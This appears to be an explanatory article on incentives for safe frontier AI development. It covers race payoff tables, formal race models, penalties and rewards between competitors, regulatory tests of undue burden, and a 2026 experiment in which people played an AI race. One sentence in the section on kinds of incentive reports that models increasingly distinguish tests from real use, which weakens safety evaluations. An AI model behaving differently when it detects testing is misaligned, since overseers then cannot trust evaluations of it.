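# Incentives for safe AI development that do not unduly restrict developers

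## Why safety can cost speed, and when a restriction is undue

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can make their systems safer by testing them for longer, guarding them against theft and misuse, and training them to behave as people intend. These precautions take money and time, and a company that skips them may overtake one that does not. Governments, and sometimes the companies themselves, therefore look for ways to make these precautions worthwhile for developers, such as fines, subsidies, binding pledges, legal protection, audits and agreed slowdowns. Each of these measures can also slow progress that would have benefited patients, scientists and many others who don't build models. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

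### The safety cost

The safety cost is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by following safety precautions. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The announcement came in an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic wanted to use the delay to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches human intentions. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment, so their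 salaries are part of the safety cost. Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, so the delay also costs money if machines sit idle.

Researchers call the performance lost in making a model safer the safety tax or alignment tax. For models that reason step by step, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's score on reasoning tasks from before safety training to after. If the score holds or rises, the tax is zero.

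Researchers disagree about how often safety training causes no loss of general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the loss as an inevitable result of safety training. It cites Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. Later methods reduced the loss but did not quite eliminate it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, points out that the studies measure different things under different protocols, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. That seems sounder, since results from a handful of training methods cannot show that every method must reduce general ability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that mixing synthetic data into a model's ordinary training data had only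 a marginal effect on general capabilities.

It also helps to distinguish what safety work costs from how much it reduces a model's capability. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) does this by fixing a safety target, then measuring both the resources needed to reach it and the capability lost in the process. The lost capability can be expressed as the training compute needed to regain it, which allows lost performance to be compared with money spent.

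Competition makes delays, weaker models and time spent on safety more damaging to a company. If a company with no rivals delays a product by six weeks, it collects its revenue six weeks late, but a company with rivals may lose its customers. Customers might accept a slightly weaker model if it were the only one available, but they can switch if a rival offers a better one. And while one company's engineers work on safety, a rival's are working on its next release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes this as the industry's current position: firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and firms that delay a release for more tests risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice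 when competing with other countries.

The pressure is worst in a race, where finishing first brings a much larger gain than finishing later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers in the United States and China are already in a race and are keeping safety work to a minimum for the sake of speed. It cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, and Anthropic's delay is evidence against the claim. Anthropic told investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Because a prospectus is meant to list possible risks, this statement shows that Anthropic takes these effects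 seriously, but not how large they are.

### Two companies and a table

A small example with invented numbers shows why good intentions may not be enough. Companies A and B compete for a market worth $100 million in profit. Precautions cost $10 million. If both companies make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one skips precautions, it arrives first and takes $80 million, leaving $20 million for the other. A company that skips also runs a one-in-four chance of an accident that costs it $100 million, an expected loss of $25 million. The expected profits, in millions of dollars, are these:

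| | B takes precautions | B skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | A 40, B 40 | A 10, B 55 |
| **A skips precautions** | A 55, B 10 | A 25, B 25 |

Both companies would rather be careful together (40 each) than careless together (25 each). But each does better by being careless, whatever the other does. If B is careful, A gets 55 by being careless and 40 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 25 by being careless and 10 by being careful. A therefore gains 15 from carelessness in either case. B has the same incentive, so they end up with 25 each.

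The result depends on how much an accident hurts the company that causes it. If the expected loss is above 40, neither company skips precautions, even without a regulator. If it is below 10, both do better by skipping them together, so a rule requiring precautions would waste money as far as these two companies are concerned. Between those values, the companies are trapped, because each skips precautions even though both would do better if neither did.

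Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, calls the real version of this trap a "collective action problem". Before 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Now it separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not commit to adopting unilaterally. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

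Some of the remaining promises depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model for as long as safety requires if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic has weaker ones. In the table, the first condition removes company B. The second puts B in the left-hand column, where A still gains 15 by skipping, so a promise is needed. The weakness is that Anthropic, as it concedes, will often not know whether the conditions hold.

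In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. About a month later, the company announced the six-week delay. So a company will sometimes delay for safety on its own, at least when the delay is a matter of weeks.

### The first formal model

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that *AI and Society* published in 2016. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its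 own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when the safety level is μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

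With μ at 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between the two teams eliminates the risk. The least expected result is that if the two hostile teams each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. These results follow from assumptions, not observation, and the model has each team make a single choice with no regulator. The model is most useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk.

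### External harm

Neither the table nor the model of Armstrong and colleagues includes anyone outside the race. External harm, which falls on people other than the developer who caused it, can justify intervention even without a race.

If company A were alone in its market, without B, it would spend 10 on precautions to avoid an expected loss of 25 without being told to. Now suppose that A bears only 5 of that loss and strangers bear the other 20. Skipping the precautions saves A 10 and exposes it to an expected loss of only 5, so A skips them. Society as a whole takes on an expected loss of 25 to save 10. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure and give the example of AI tools that produce fake intimate images of real people, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to victims. The incentive to prevent harm is even weaker when the harm is diffuse, slow to appear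 or hard to trace.

Making A pay for the harm it causes other people solves this only as far as A can pay. If an accident costs other people $80 million but A would go bankrupt after paying $10 million of it, A's expected loss from skipping is only $7.5 million, so it still skips. Insurance can close this gap for ordinary accidents. But Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic one, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

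### Kinds of incentive

In the two-company table, a company gains an extra 15 by skipping precautions. A penalty above 15 for skipping them, or a reward above 15 for taking them, makes taking them the better choice. If inspectors catch only half of those who skip, the penalty has to exceed 30. Nobody has to pay a penalty that works, but a reward that works has to be paid to both companies. A penalty mistakenly applied to harmless work may stop that work, while a misplaced reward wastes money.

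Rules can also apply either before release or after harm occurs. A rule applied before release, such as mandatory testing, can prevent harm too large for any company to pay for. But the regulator must know what to test, and Bengio and colleagues report that current tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Liability, the duty to compensate people after harm, leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who probably knows best which ones are cheap. But victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with users and with the firms that build or deploy applications based on the model.

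Finally, a scheme may be voluntary or mandatory. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. A voluntary scheme is quick to start and easy to revise, but a company can leave when staying in becomes expensive. A mandatory scheme also binds reluctant companies, but mistakes in its rules are harder to correct.

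### When a restriction is undue

People who call a rule excessive may be applying one of at least three different tests, and a rule can fail any one of them while passing the others.

The first question is whether the rule prevents development whose benefits exceed its expected harm, which is over-regulation in the strict sense. Imagine a model for reading medical scans that would bring $500 million in benefits and $50 million in expected harm. A regulator demands proof that the model will never make a dangerous error. No developer can supply such proof, so the model never reaches a hospital. This is over-regulation even though no cheaper rule would reduce the harm to zero and, if only large companies build such models, the rule burdens no small ones.

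Under the second test, a rule is undue if it is more burdensome than another rule that provides the same safety. Suppose large developers must hold every new model for six months, but testers make all their findings in the first two. Worthwhile models still come out and small developers are exempt, but the last four months of each delay add no safety.

The third test is whether a rule burdens small developers without reducing risk. For example, fifty small companies whose models are too weak to do serious harm might each spend $10,000 a year on a safety report and carry on with their work. Normally the rule would also fail the second test, since exempting these companies would save money without reducing safety. But if checking who qualifies for the exemption costs the regulator $1 million a year, the universal rule is cheaper, though still unfair to the fifty companies.

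Regulators often try to spare small developers by applying rules only above a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The threshold is an easy test of size, but it is becoming a worse test of risk because developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which the threshold does not count.

The first test is the hardest to apply because it requires estimating harms that mostly have not happened yet. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." The second test does not require estimating the harm from a catastrophe, but it does require a way to tell whether two rules are equally safe, which is difficult with weak testing methods.

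All three tests depend on a regulator that is trying to serve the public. In regulatory capture, the regulator instead serves the companies it oversees. AI regulation is vulnerable to this because outsiders often have to ask developers what went wrong in training and how their models did on internal tests. Capture can make rules too lax, but it can also make them strict if large companies favor requirements that their smaller rivals cannot afford.

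## Penalties and rewards in a model race

The two companies in the earlier table chose only once. Real developers choose again with every model, and they notice what competitors get away with. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; final version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2020) includes both facts in a model of an AI race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties and rewards, and finds that an effective penalty can make a whole industry too cautious. The researchers had no data on real races, so the results below, like those of Armstrong and colleagues, follow from assumptions.

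### The moves and the payoffs

Two companies race to the same goal, such as an AI system good enough to dominate a market. The first to reach it wins a prize, *B*, which they split if they arrive together. In each round, a company makes either a safe move or an unsafe one. A safe move costs *c*, the safety cost, and takes the company one step forward. An unsafe move costs nothing and takes it *s* steps forward, where *s*, the speed advantage, is greater than 1. The goal is *W* steps away, so a company needs *W* rounds if it always moves safely and *W*/*s* if it never does.

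Early products bring in some money along the way. The market pays *b* per round, and the companies share it in proportion to their speed. With the values that Han and colleagues use in most of their examples (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5), a company earns the following from one round:

| | Rival makes a safe move | Rival makes an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe move** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
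| **Unsafe move** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

The unsafe move earns 1.4 more against either kind of rival. (In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play the race with these same four numbers.)

The setback risk, *p_r*, discourages companies from skipping precautions. It is the probability that a company that skips them in every round will have an accident that wipes out all its gains. A company that skips them half the time runs half that risk, and one that always takes them runs none.

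The prize is much larger than the earnings from any single round. Suppose that *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100. Two companies that are always safe finish together after 100 rounds and get 5,000 each, which is 50 per round, or 51 with the money from early products. A company that is always unsafe and faces a safe one takes the whole prize after about 67 rounds. That is 150 per round, plus 2.4 from products, but only if it avoids an accident. The average payoffs per round over a whole race are therefore:

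| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | *B*/(2*W*) + 1 = 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/*W* + 2.4) = 152.4(1 − *p_r*) | (1 − *p_r*)(*sB*/(2*W*) + 2) = 77(1 − *p_r*) |

The model's 100 companies race in pairs and change strategies mainly by imitation, rather than by working out the best reply to a rival. From time to time, one company compares its average payoff with another's and may copy that company's strategy. If the other company earns *d* more, the probability of copying it is 1/(1 + e^(−λ*d*)), where λ measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. At λ = 0.1, a company copies one that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%. At λ = 0.01, the probability is 52%, barely above the 50% for companies with equal payoffs. Very occasionally, a company also tries a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can come back.

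### Three zones

Leave aside what companies will do and ask only which outcome makes them richer. The money from early products hardly matters next to the prize, so two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones when

*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p_r*) × *sB*/(2*W*).

Dividing both sides by *B*/(2*W*) leaves 1 > (1 − *p_r*)*s*, or *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*. The boundary, 1 − 1/*s*, is also the share of time that skipping precautions saves. When *s* = 1.5, unsafe companies finish in two thirds of the time, and as a group they do better by skipping precautions if the chance of losing everything is below one third.

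Predicting which strategy will spread requires the concept of risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. This average matters because a strategy that spreads by imitation passes through every mix of the two, from almost no companies using it to almost all. In a large population, one company that tries the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to convert all the others than one company that tries the alternative.

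To check whether safety is risk-dominant, add up each row of the table. A safe company gets about *B*/(2*W*) from a safe rival and almost nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets *sB*/*W* from a safe rival and *sB*/(2*W*) from an unsafe one, each times 1 − *p_r*. Safety wins when

*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p_r*) × 3*sB*/(2*W*),

which simplifies to *p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). For *s* = 1.5 this boundary is 0.78. The two boundaries divide the possible levels of risk into three zones, and one level from each shows how they differ:

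| Setback risk | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | An unsafe company earns against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 |

At a risk of 0.2, companies do better if they all skip precautions, and by imitating each other they end up doing so. At 0.6, they would do better if they were all safe, but an unsafe company that meets a safe one earns 61, more than safe companies earn from each other. Companies therefore copy the unsafe ones until all are unsafe and each earns 30.8. A risk of 0.6 falls in the dilemma zone, the only range in which Han and colleagues see a need for regulation. Above 0.78, imitation leads companies to adopt precautions without outside help.

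I would not lean too heavily on that last result.

Even at a risk of 0.9, a lone safe company among unsafe ones earns 0.6 while its rivals earn 7.7. An industry that has abandoned precautions could stay that way for a long time, until enough companies happen to become safe that they benefit from meeting each other.

Incentives also vary within the dilemma zone. Above a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67, a company that faces a safe rival earns more by being safe as well. At 0.7, it earns 51 for being safe and 45.7 for being careless. Companies in this part of the zone would stay safe if they could trust each other to do the same, so credible inspections might be enough. Below 0.67, a company earns more by being careless even when it is certain that its rival is safe.

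Two familiar remedies for carelessness fail in a race like this. The first is to cooperate initially and then copy the opponent's last move, which encourages cooperation in many repeated games. Here, a company that does this against a careless rival falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up, and loses the prize. The second is to catch careless companies and take away what they earned in that round. They lose only about 2, while winning is worth 75 or 150 per round. To deter carelessness, a penalty must reduce the prize or slow the company down.

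Adding competitors widens the range of risk levels at which the dilemma occurs. With *N* companies in each race, the lower boundary stays the same, but the upper one rises to 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For five companies and *s* = 1.5, the upper boundary is 0.94, so the dilemma covers most levels of risk. This happens because one careless company can take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain a careless company. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that the conflict shrinks considerably when companies differ widely in how many others they compete with and copy.

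All of this applies to short races, in which the prize per round is much larger than the income from early products. If the goal is very far away, companies can instead be more careful than is good for their profits. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, two safe companies earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − *p_r*), so unsafe development is more profitable for the group when the risk is below 0.5. But companies that start safe and then copy their rivals beat unsafe ones at any risk above 0.25, because losing the first round no longer loses them a significant prize. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should therefore encourage risk-taking when the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5. This conclusion depends heavily on the safety cost, which in this example takes half of a safe company's income.

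### Slowing a careless rival

In the 2021 version, competitors impose the penalties. A safe company might report a careless one to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it. This slows the careless company by an amount β, but it takes effort, so it also slows the punisher by an amount α. The punisher imposes the penalty in any round that follows an unsafe move, and it leaves safe companies alone.

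Take first a crude penalty that costs the punisher as much as it costs the target, so that α = β. After the first round the unsafe company moves at speed *s* − α, and it needs *r* = (*W* − α)/(*s* − α) rounds to finish. It still arrives first, because both companies have lost the same amount of speed, but it works longer for the same prize, so its payoff from a punisher falls from *sB*/*W* per round to *B*/*r*. Two punishers have no reason to punish each other and earn what two safe companies earn. Punishing is then risk-dominant over carelessness when

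*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p_r*) × (*sB*/(2*W*) + *B*/*r*),

or *p_r* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*).

The preprint that Han and colleagues posted in October 2020 has 2*Wr* in this formula instead of 2*W*/*r*, apparently a misprint. Without a penalty, *r* is *W*/*s*, so 2*W*/*r* is 2*s* and the formula correctly gives the old boundary, 1 − 1/(3*s*). The printed version gives a boundary above 0.999 for the same case, which would mean that a penalty of zero makes safety almost impossible. Han and colleagues also remark that the condition is easier to meet when *r* is small, which fits the misprinted formula. With the corrected formula, a large *r* helps, which agrees with their advice to slow the rival as much as possible.

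When *W* is large, the corrected boundary is close to 1 − 1/(3*s* − 2α). With *s* = 1.5, a penalty α of 0.75 lowers the boundary from 0.78 to 0.67, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 0.60. A penalty of 1.5 lowers it to 0.33 and eliminates the dilemma zone. But a penalty of 1 already stops the punisher's progress, and at 1.5 neither company ever finishes. The threat works because punishers also race each other, and those races go well. However, a company with shareholders might not carry out a threat that does it so much harm.

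Punishment doesn't eliminate carelessness even when punishers have the advantage. Once everyone is safe, companies that would punish earn the same as companies that wouldn't, so the number of punishers drifts at random. When it drifts low enough, careless companies can spread again, and the cycle starts over.

Suppose the penalty is efficient, meaning that it slows the punisher a little (α = 0.1) and the target a lot (β = 1). The punisher then moves at 0.9 and the careless company at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race and takes the entire prize, earning about 92 per round including product income. Two careless companies never earn more than 77 each when they race each other. A company therefore does better as a punisher whichever rival it meets, at every level of setback risk, including zero.

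Over-regulation arises in the model because the penalty responds to the unsafe move regardless of how dangerous it is. At a setback risk of 0.1, careless companies would earn 69.3 each. An efficient penalty pushes them toward safety, where they earn 51 each, about a quarter less.

This matters for governments, although they are not players in the race. When a government fines a company, the company's rivals lose nothing, so α is zero. The model's efficient penalties are the closest to ordinary regulation, and they are the ones that cause over-regulation. Han reports that punishing only companies that broke a voluntary safety pledge avoids this problem in the model.

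Competitors also have motives that a regulator shouldn't have. Han and colleagues acknowledge that companies may want to slow a rival simply to get ahead, for example with a cyberattack. In their model, however, only safe companies punish, and they punish only unsafe moves. If companies could report each other, some accusations would presumably be false, and those would slow careful developers.

### Helping a careful rival

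Rewards, like penalties, change the companies' speed. A rewarding company is always safe, and when its rival makes a safe move, it gives up α of its own speed to make the rival faster by β. It might do this by sharing knowledge or lending staff. Unsafe rivals still win, because they lose only the help and are not penalized.

When two rewarders meet, each gives α and receives β, so both move at 1 + β − α. They share the prize at that speed, and rewarding is risk-dominant over carelessness when

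*B*(1 + β − α)/(2*W*) > (1 − *p_r*) × 3*sB*/(2*W*),

or *p_r* > 1 − (1 + β − α)/(3*s*).

If a reward slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient, the boundary stays at 1 − 1/(3*s*). A reward therefore has to add more speed than it takes away, although a penalty can work even if it is wasteful. In one of the paper's examples, a reward slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3. Two developers who reward each other then move at 2.5, and with *s* = 1.5 the boundary is 1 − 2.5/4.5, or 0.44. This removes three quarters of the dilemma zone, which ran from 0.33 to 0.78 without rewards.

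The example assumes a very large reward. A company that receives it without giving one moves at speed 4, more than twice as fast as a careless company. If competitors could speed each other up this much while slowing themselves by only half as much, they would have good reason to cooperate even if nobody cared about safety. It is hard to think of an exchange of staff or knowledge between rival AI developers that would help nearly this much, so the example is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

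Rewarders also lose to safe companies that accept help and give none. In the example, two rewarders earn 126 each per round. A safe company that gives no help earns 401 against a rewarder, and the rewarder, which has given away more speed than it had, earns 1. Companies copy the free rider, and rewarders disappear. This leaves a population of ordinary safe companies, which careless companies can invade, and rewarders can then invade the careless companies. Rewarders are never common in this cycle, but they help bring safe companies back.

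The same weakness explains why rewards don't lead to over-regulation. When β exceeds α by more than 2, rewards are so generous that rewarders beat careless companies even at a low setback risk. But free riders soon replace the rewarders, and at a low risk careless companies replace the free riders. The industry goes back to taking risks, which makes it richest at that level of risk.

Penalties usually reduce carelessness in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards do, except when rewards cost the giver a great deal but have a much larger effect. With a cost of 1.5, an effect of 3 and a setback risk of 0.75, simulations left fewer careless companies under rewards than under penalties. When Han and colleagues combined punishers and rewarders in one population, the punishers outcompeted the rewarders, and carelessness was about the same as with punishers alone.

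### When nobody knows the risk

A regulator who knew the setback risk could tell which zone applied, but regulators rarely know such risks in time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980, in what is called the Collingridge dilemma. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to change. Han and colleagues use this dilemma to argue that rewards are the safer choice for AI. If the risk turns out to be low, a reward has done no harm, while a penalty may have stopped useful work. They prefer strong penalties where the risk is known to be high, such as for new aircraft and medical products.

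Suppose a regulator in the model above thinks the setback risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. An efficient penalty that makes everyone safe brings each company 51 in both cases. If the regulator does nothing, each company earns 69.3 when the risk is low and 30.8 when it is high, an average of about 50. The penalty therefore loses 18.3 in the first case and gains 20.2 in the second, which makes it nearly equal to inaction on average. A regulator who could find out the true risk first would use the penalty only when the risk is high, and each company would earn 69.3 or 51, an average of about 60. In this example, learning the risk helps far more than choosing the better of a penalty and inaction without knowing it.

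Rewards look better in this comparison because they leave the 69.3 unchanged, but they do so only because rewarders die out when the risk is low. A government that funds precautions from taxes doesn't die out when its policy is mistaken, so it can keep paying companies to be careful where care isn't worth the cost. A large enough subsidy would move companies toward safety in the low-risk zone, just as a penalty does. The argument that rewards cannot over-regulate therefore applies to help between companies and is much weaker for public subsidies. Han and colleagues also cite the historical use of rewards in British innovation policy, but those rewards paid people to innovate, so they are weak evidence about paying people to be careful.

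### People outside the race

The model measures welfare by the average payoff of the developers. It includes no customers or bystanders, so an accident is bad only because the company that caused it loses its gains. The earlier paper includes a version in which an accident also hurts the other company in the race, and the boundaries for short races don't change. This offers limited reassurance, because a safe company that is losing to an unsafe one earns only 0.6 per round and so has almost nothing to lose, and people outside the race still don't count. Han and colleagues defend their focus by saying that the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively, but the payoff table doesn't include users either.

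It takes one extra term to see what external harm would do. Suppose that for every dollar a company loses in an accident, outsiders lose *h* dollars. Society then prefers safe development when

1 > *s* × (1 − *p_r* − *hp_r*), or *p_r* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

When *h* is zero, this is the original boundary of 0.33. It falls to 0.17 if outsiders lose as much as the company does, and to 0.03 if they lose nine times as much. The upper boundary stays at 0.78, because companies copy whatever is profitable for them and outsiders' losses don't reduce their profits. External harm therefore turns most of the low-risk zone into a dilemma. At a setback risk of 0.2, for example, two careless companies earn 61.6 each, but if outsiders lose as much as the company does, subtracting their loss of 15.4 leaves only 46.2. A penalty that holds the companies to 51 is therefore justified, although it looks like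 over-regulation when only their earnings are counted.

A fair calculation also counts outsiders' gains, since a developer rarely captures the full value of what it makes. If outsiders gain *g* dollars for every dollar of prize, the boundary becomes (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*/(1 + *g*)). With a harm of nine and a gain of two, the boundary is 0.08, compared with 0.03 without the gain and 0.33 without the harm. A large public benefit can therefore justify more risk, but it takes a very large one to restore the original zone.

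The size of the low-risk zone also depends on the value placed on speed. Payoffs are averaged per round, so finishing in two thirds of the time counts as much as winning a prize 50% larger. This makes sense for a company that can start another race immediately, but it overvalues speed when there is only one prize. Suppose safe development takes three years and unsafe development takes two, and that money a year earlier is worth 10% more. If both companies develop unsafely, they gain 10% from their speed, which benefits them overall only if the setback risk is below 0.09. A year's head start could be worth much more for a medicine that saves lives every year, so the right figure varies by technology.

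Both corrections weaken the case against penalties. The preference for rewards rests on the chance that a technology falls in the low-risk zone, and counting outsiders and giving speed a more modest value both reduce that chance. Some chance remains, and the model still gives a good reason not to punish carelessness that endangers nobody.

The setback risk doesn't cover some harms. If criminals use a company's model for fraud, the victims bear the loss and the company may keep its whole prize. Its setback risk would then be zero, and the race model would count it among the companies that ought to hurry. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the interplay of firms, users and regulators among the open research questions. How companies behave is also an open question. Companies in the race model are either always safe or always unsafe,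 but the human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) changed course depending on whether they were ahead or behind.

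## An experiment in which people played the race

Han, who co-wrote the race models, and Elias Fernández Domingos paid people to play a version of the race, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They preregistered two predictions before collecting data. They predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect how often that player skipped precautions. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers turned to after both predictions had failed.

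### The rules and the money

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time at some stage or failed a test on the rules. The players were in their late twenties on average, and 44% were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

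The software paired strangers, who each played a company in a race for "technological supremacy." In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid the same small amounts as in the race model, where an unsafe move earns 1.4 units more than a safe one. Players could see each other's last move, earnings, risk and progress.

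As in the race model, the setback risk rose with the share of unsafe moves. Its maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Unlike in the model, a setback could happen only to a player who won or tied. For players who never vary their moves, the average earnings over a whole race are these:

| Each player's strategy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
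|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, against the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, against the same | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe, against always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The three levels of risk fall in the three zones of the race model, which predicts carelessness at 60% and care at 90%.

### More risk, same behavior

From the second round on, players made the unsafe move 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%.

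Part of the explanation may be that a little carelessness carried a low risk in both versions. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% chance of a setback and earns 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. At 60%, it earns 103. But the typical player made far more than one unsafe move. For someone who made the unsafe move 56% of the time, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% increased the chance of losing a race already won from about a third to a half, and players still did not become more careful.

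Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, as a measure of risk attitude. *Humans Are More Diverse* reanalyzed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between this choice and unsafe play, which is practically zero.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing that many players opened with an unsafe move and then reacted to their rival, which their original model had not predicted. Players in this version were unsafe 64.0% of the time, which in a simple comparison is significantly more often than in the two riskier versions. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the averages are clear.) However, the versions ran at different times and attracted different people, with South Africans making up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. Once the researchers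 adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, and allowed for the fact that players in a pair influence each other, the difference was no longer significant. The estimated odds of an unsafe move were still 22% lower at 90% risk than at 10% risk, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 12% higher. A very low risk may well encourage carelessness, but the experiment was too small to tell.

### Copying a careless rival

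The exploratory regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, all from the second round on. They estimate how the odds of an unsafe move changed with what had happened so far in the race. Odds are the probability of an unsafe move divided by the probability of a safe one, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The fullest regression gives these results:

| Situation | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe move |
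|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe, player's own was safe | 0.607 | 83% higher |
| Player is one step further ahead, after two safe moves | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Player's first move of the race was unsafe | 0.217 | 24% higher |

The rival's last move matters most. If a player is otherwise equally likely to move safely or unsafely, an unsafe move by the rival raises the chance of an unsafe reply from 50% to 65%. The p-value is 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce an association this strong. The effect of the first move is less certain and is not significant at the usual 5% level in this regression.

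Even the estimated effect of the rival's move depends on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of carelessness, an unsafe move by the rival raises the odds that the player also moves unsafely by only 33%, with a p-value of 0.057. That regression may understate the effect, because a pair can become careless by copying each other, and the method then treats part of the copying as a fixed trait of the pair. The other regression may overstate it, because a rival's unsafe move can be a reply to something the player did earlier. The second round would give a cleaner test, because the rival is a stranger whose first move cannot be a reply to anything, but the regressions pool that round with all the later ones.

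The regressions also leave most of the variation in the players' choices unexplained. The fullest one has a pseudo-R² of 0.04, whereas 0.2 to 0.4 is considered an excellent fit.

### Falling behind

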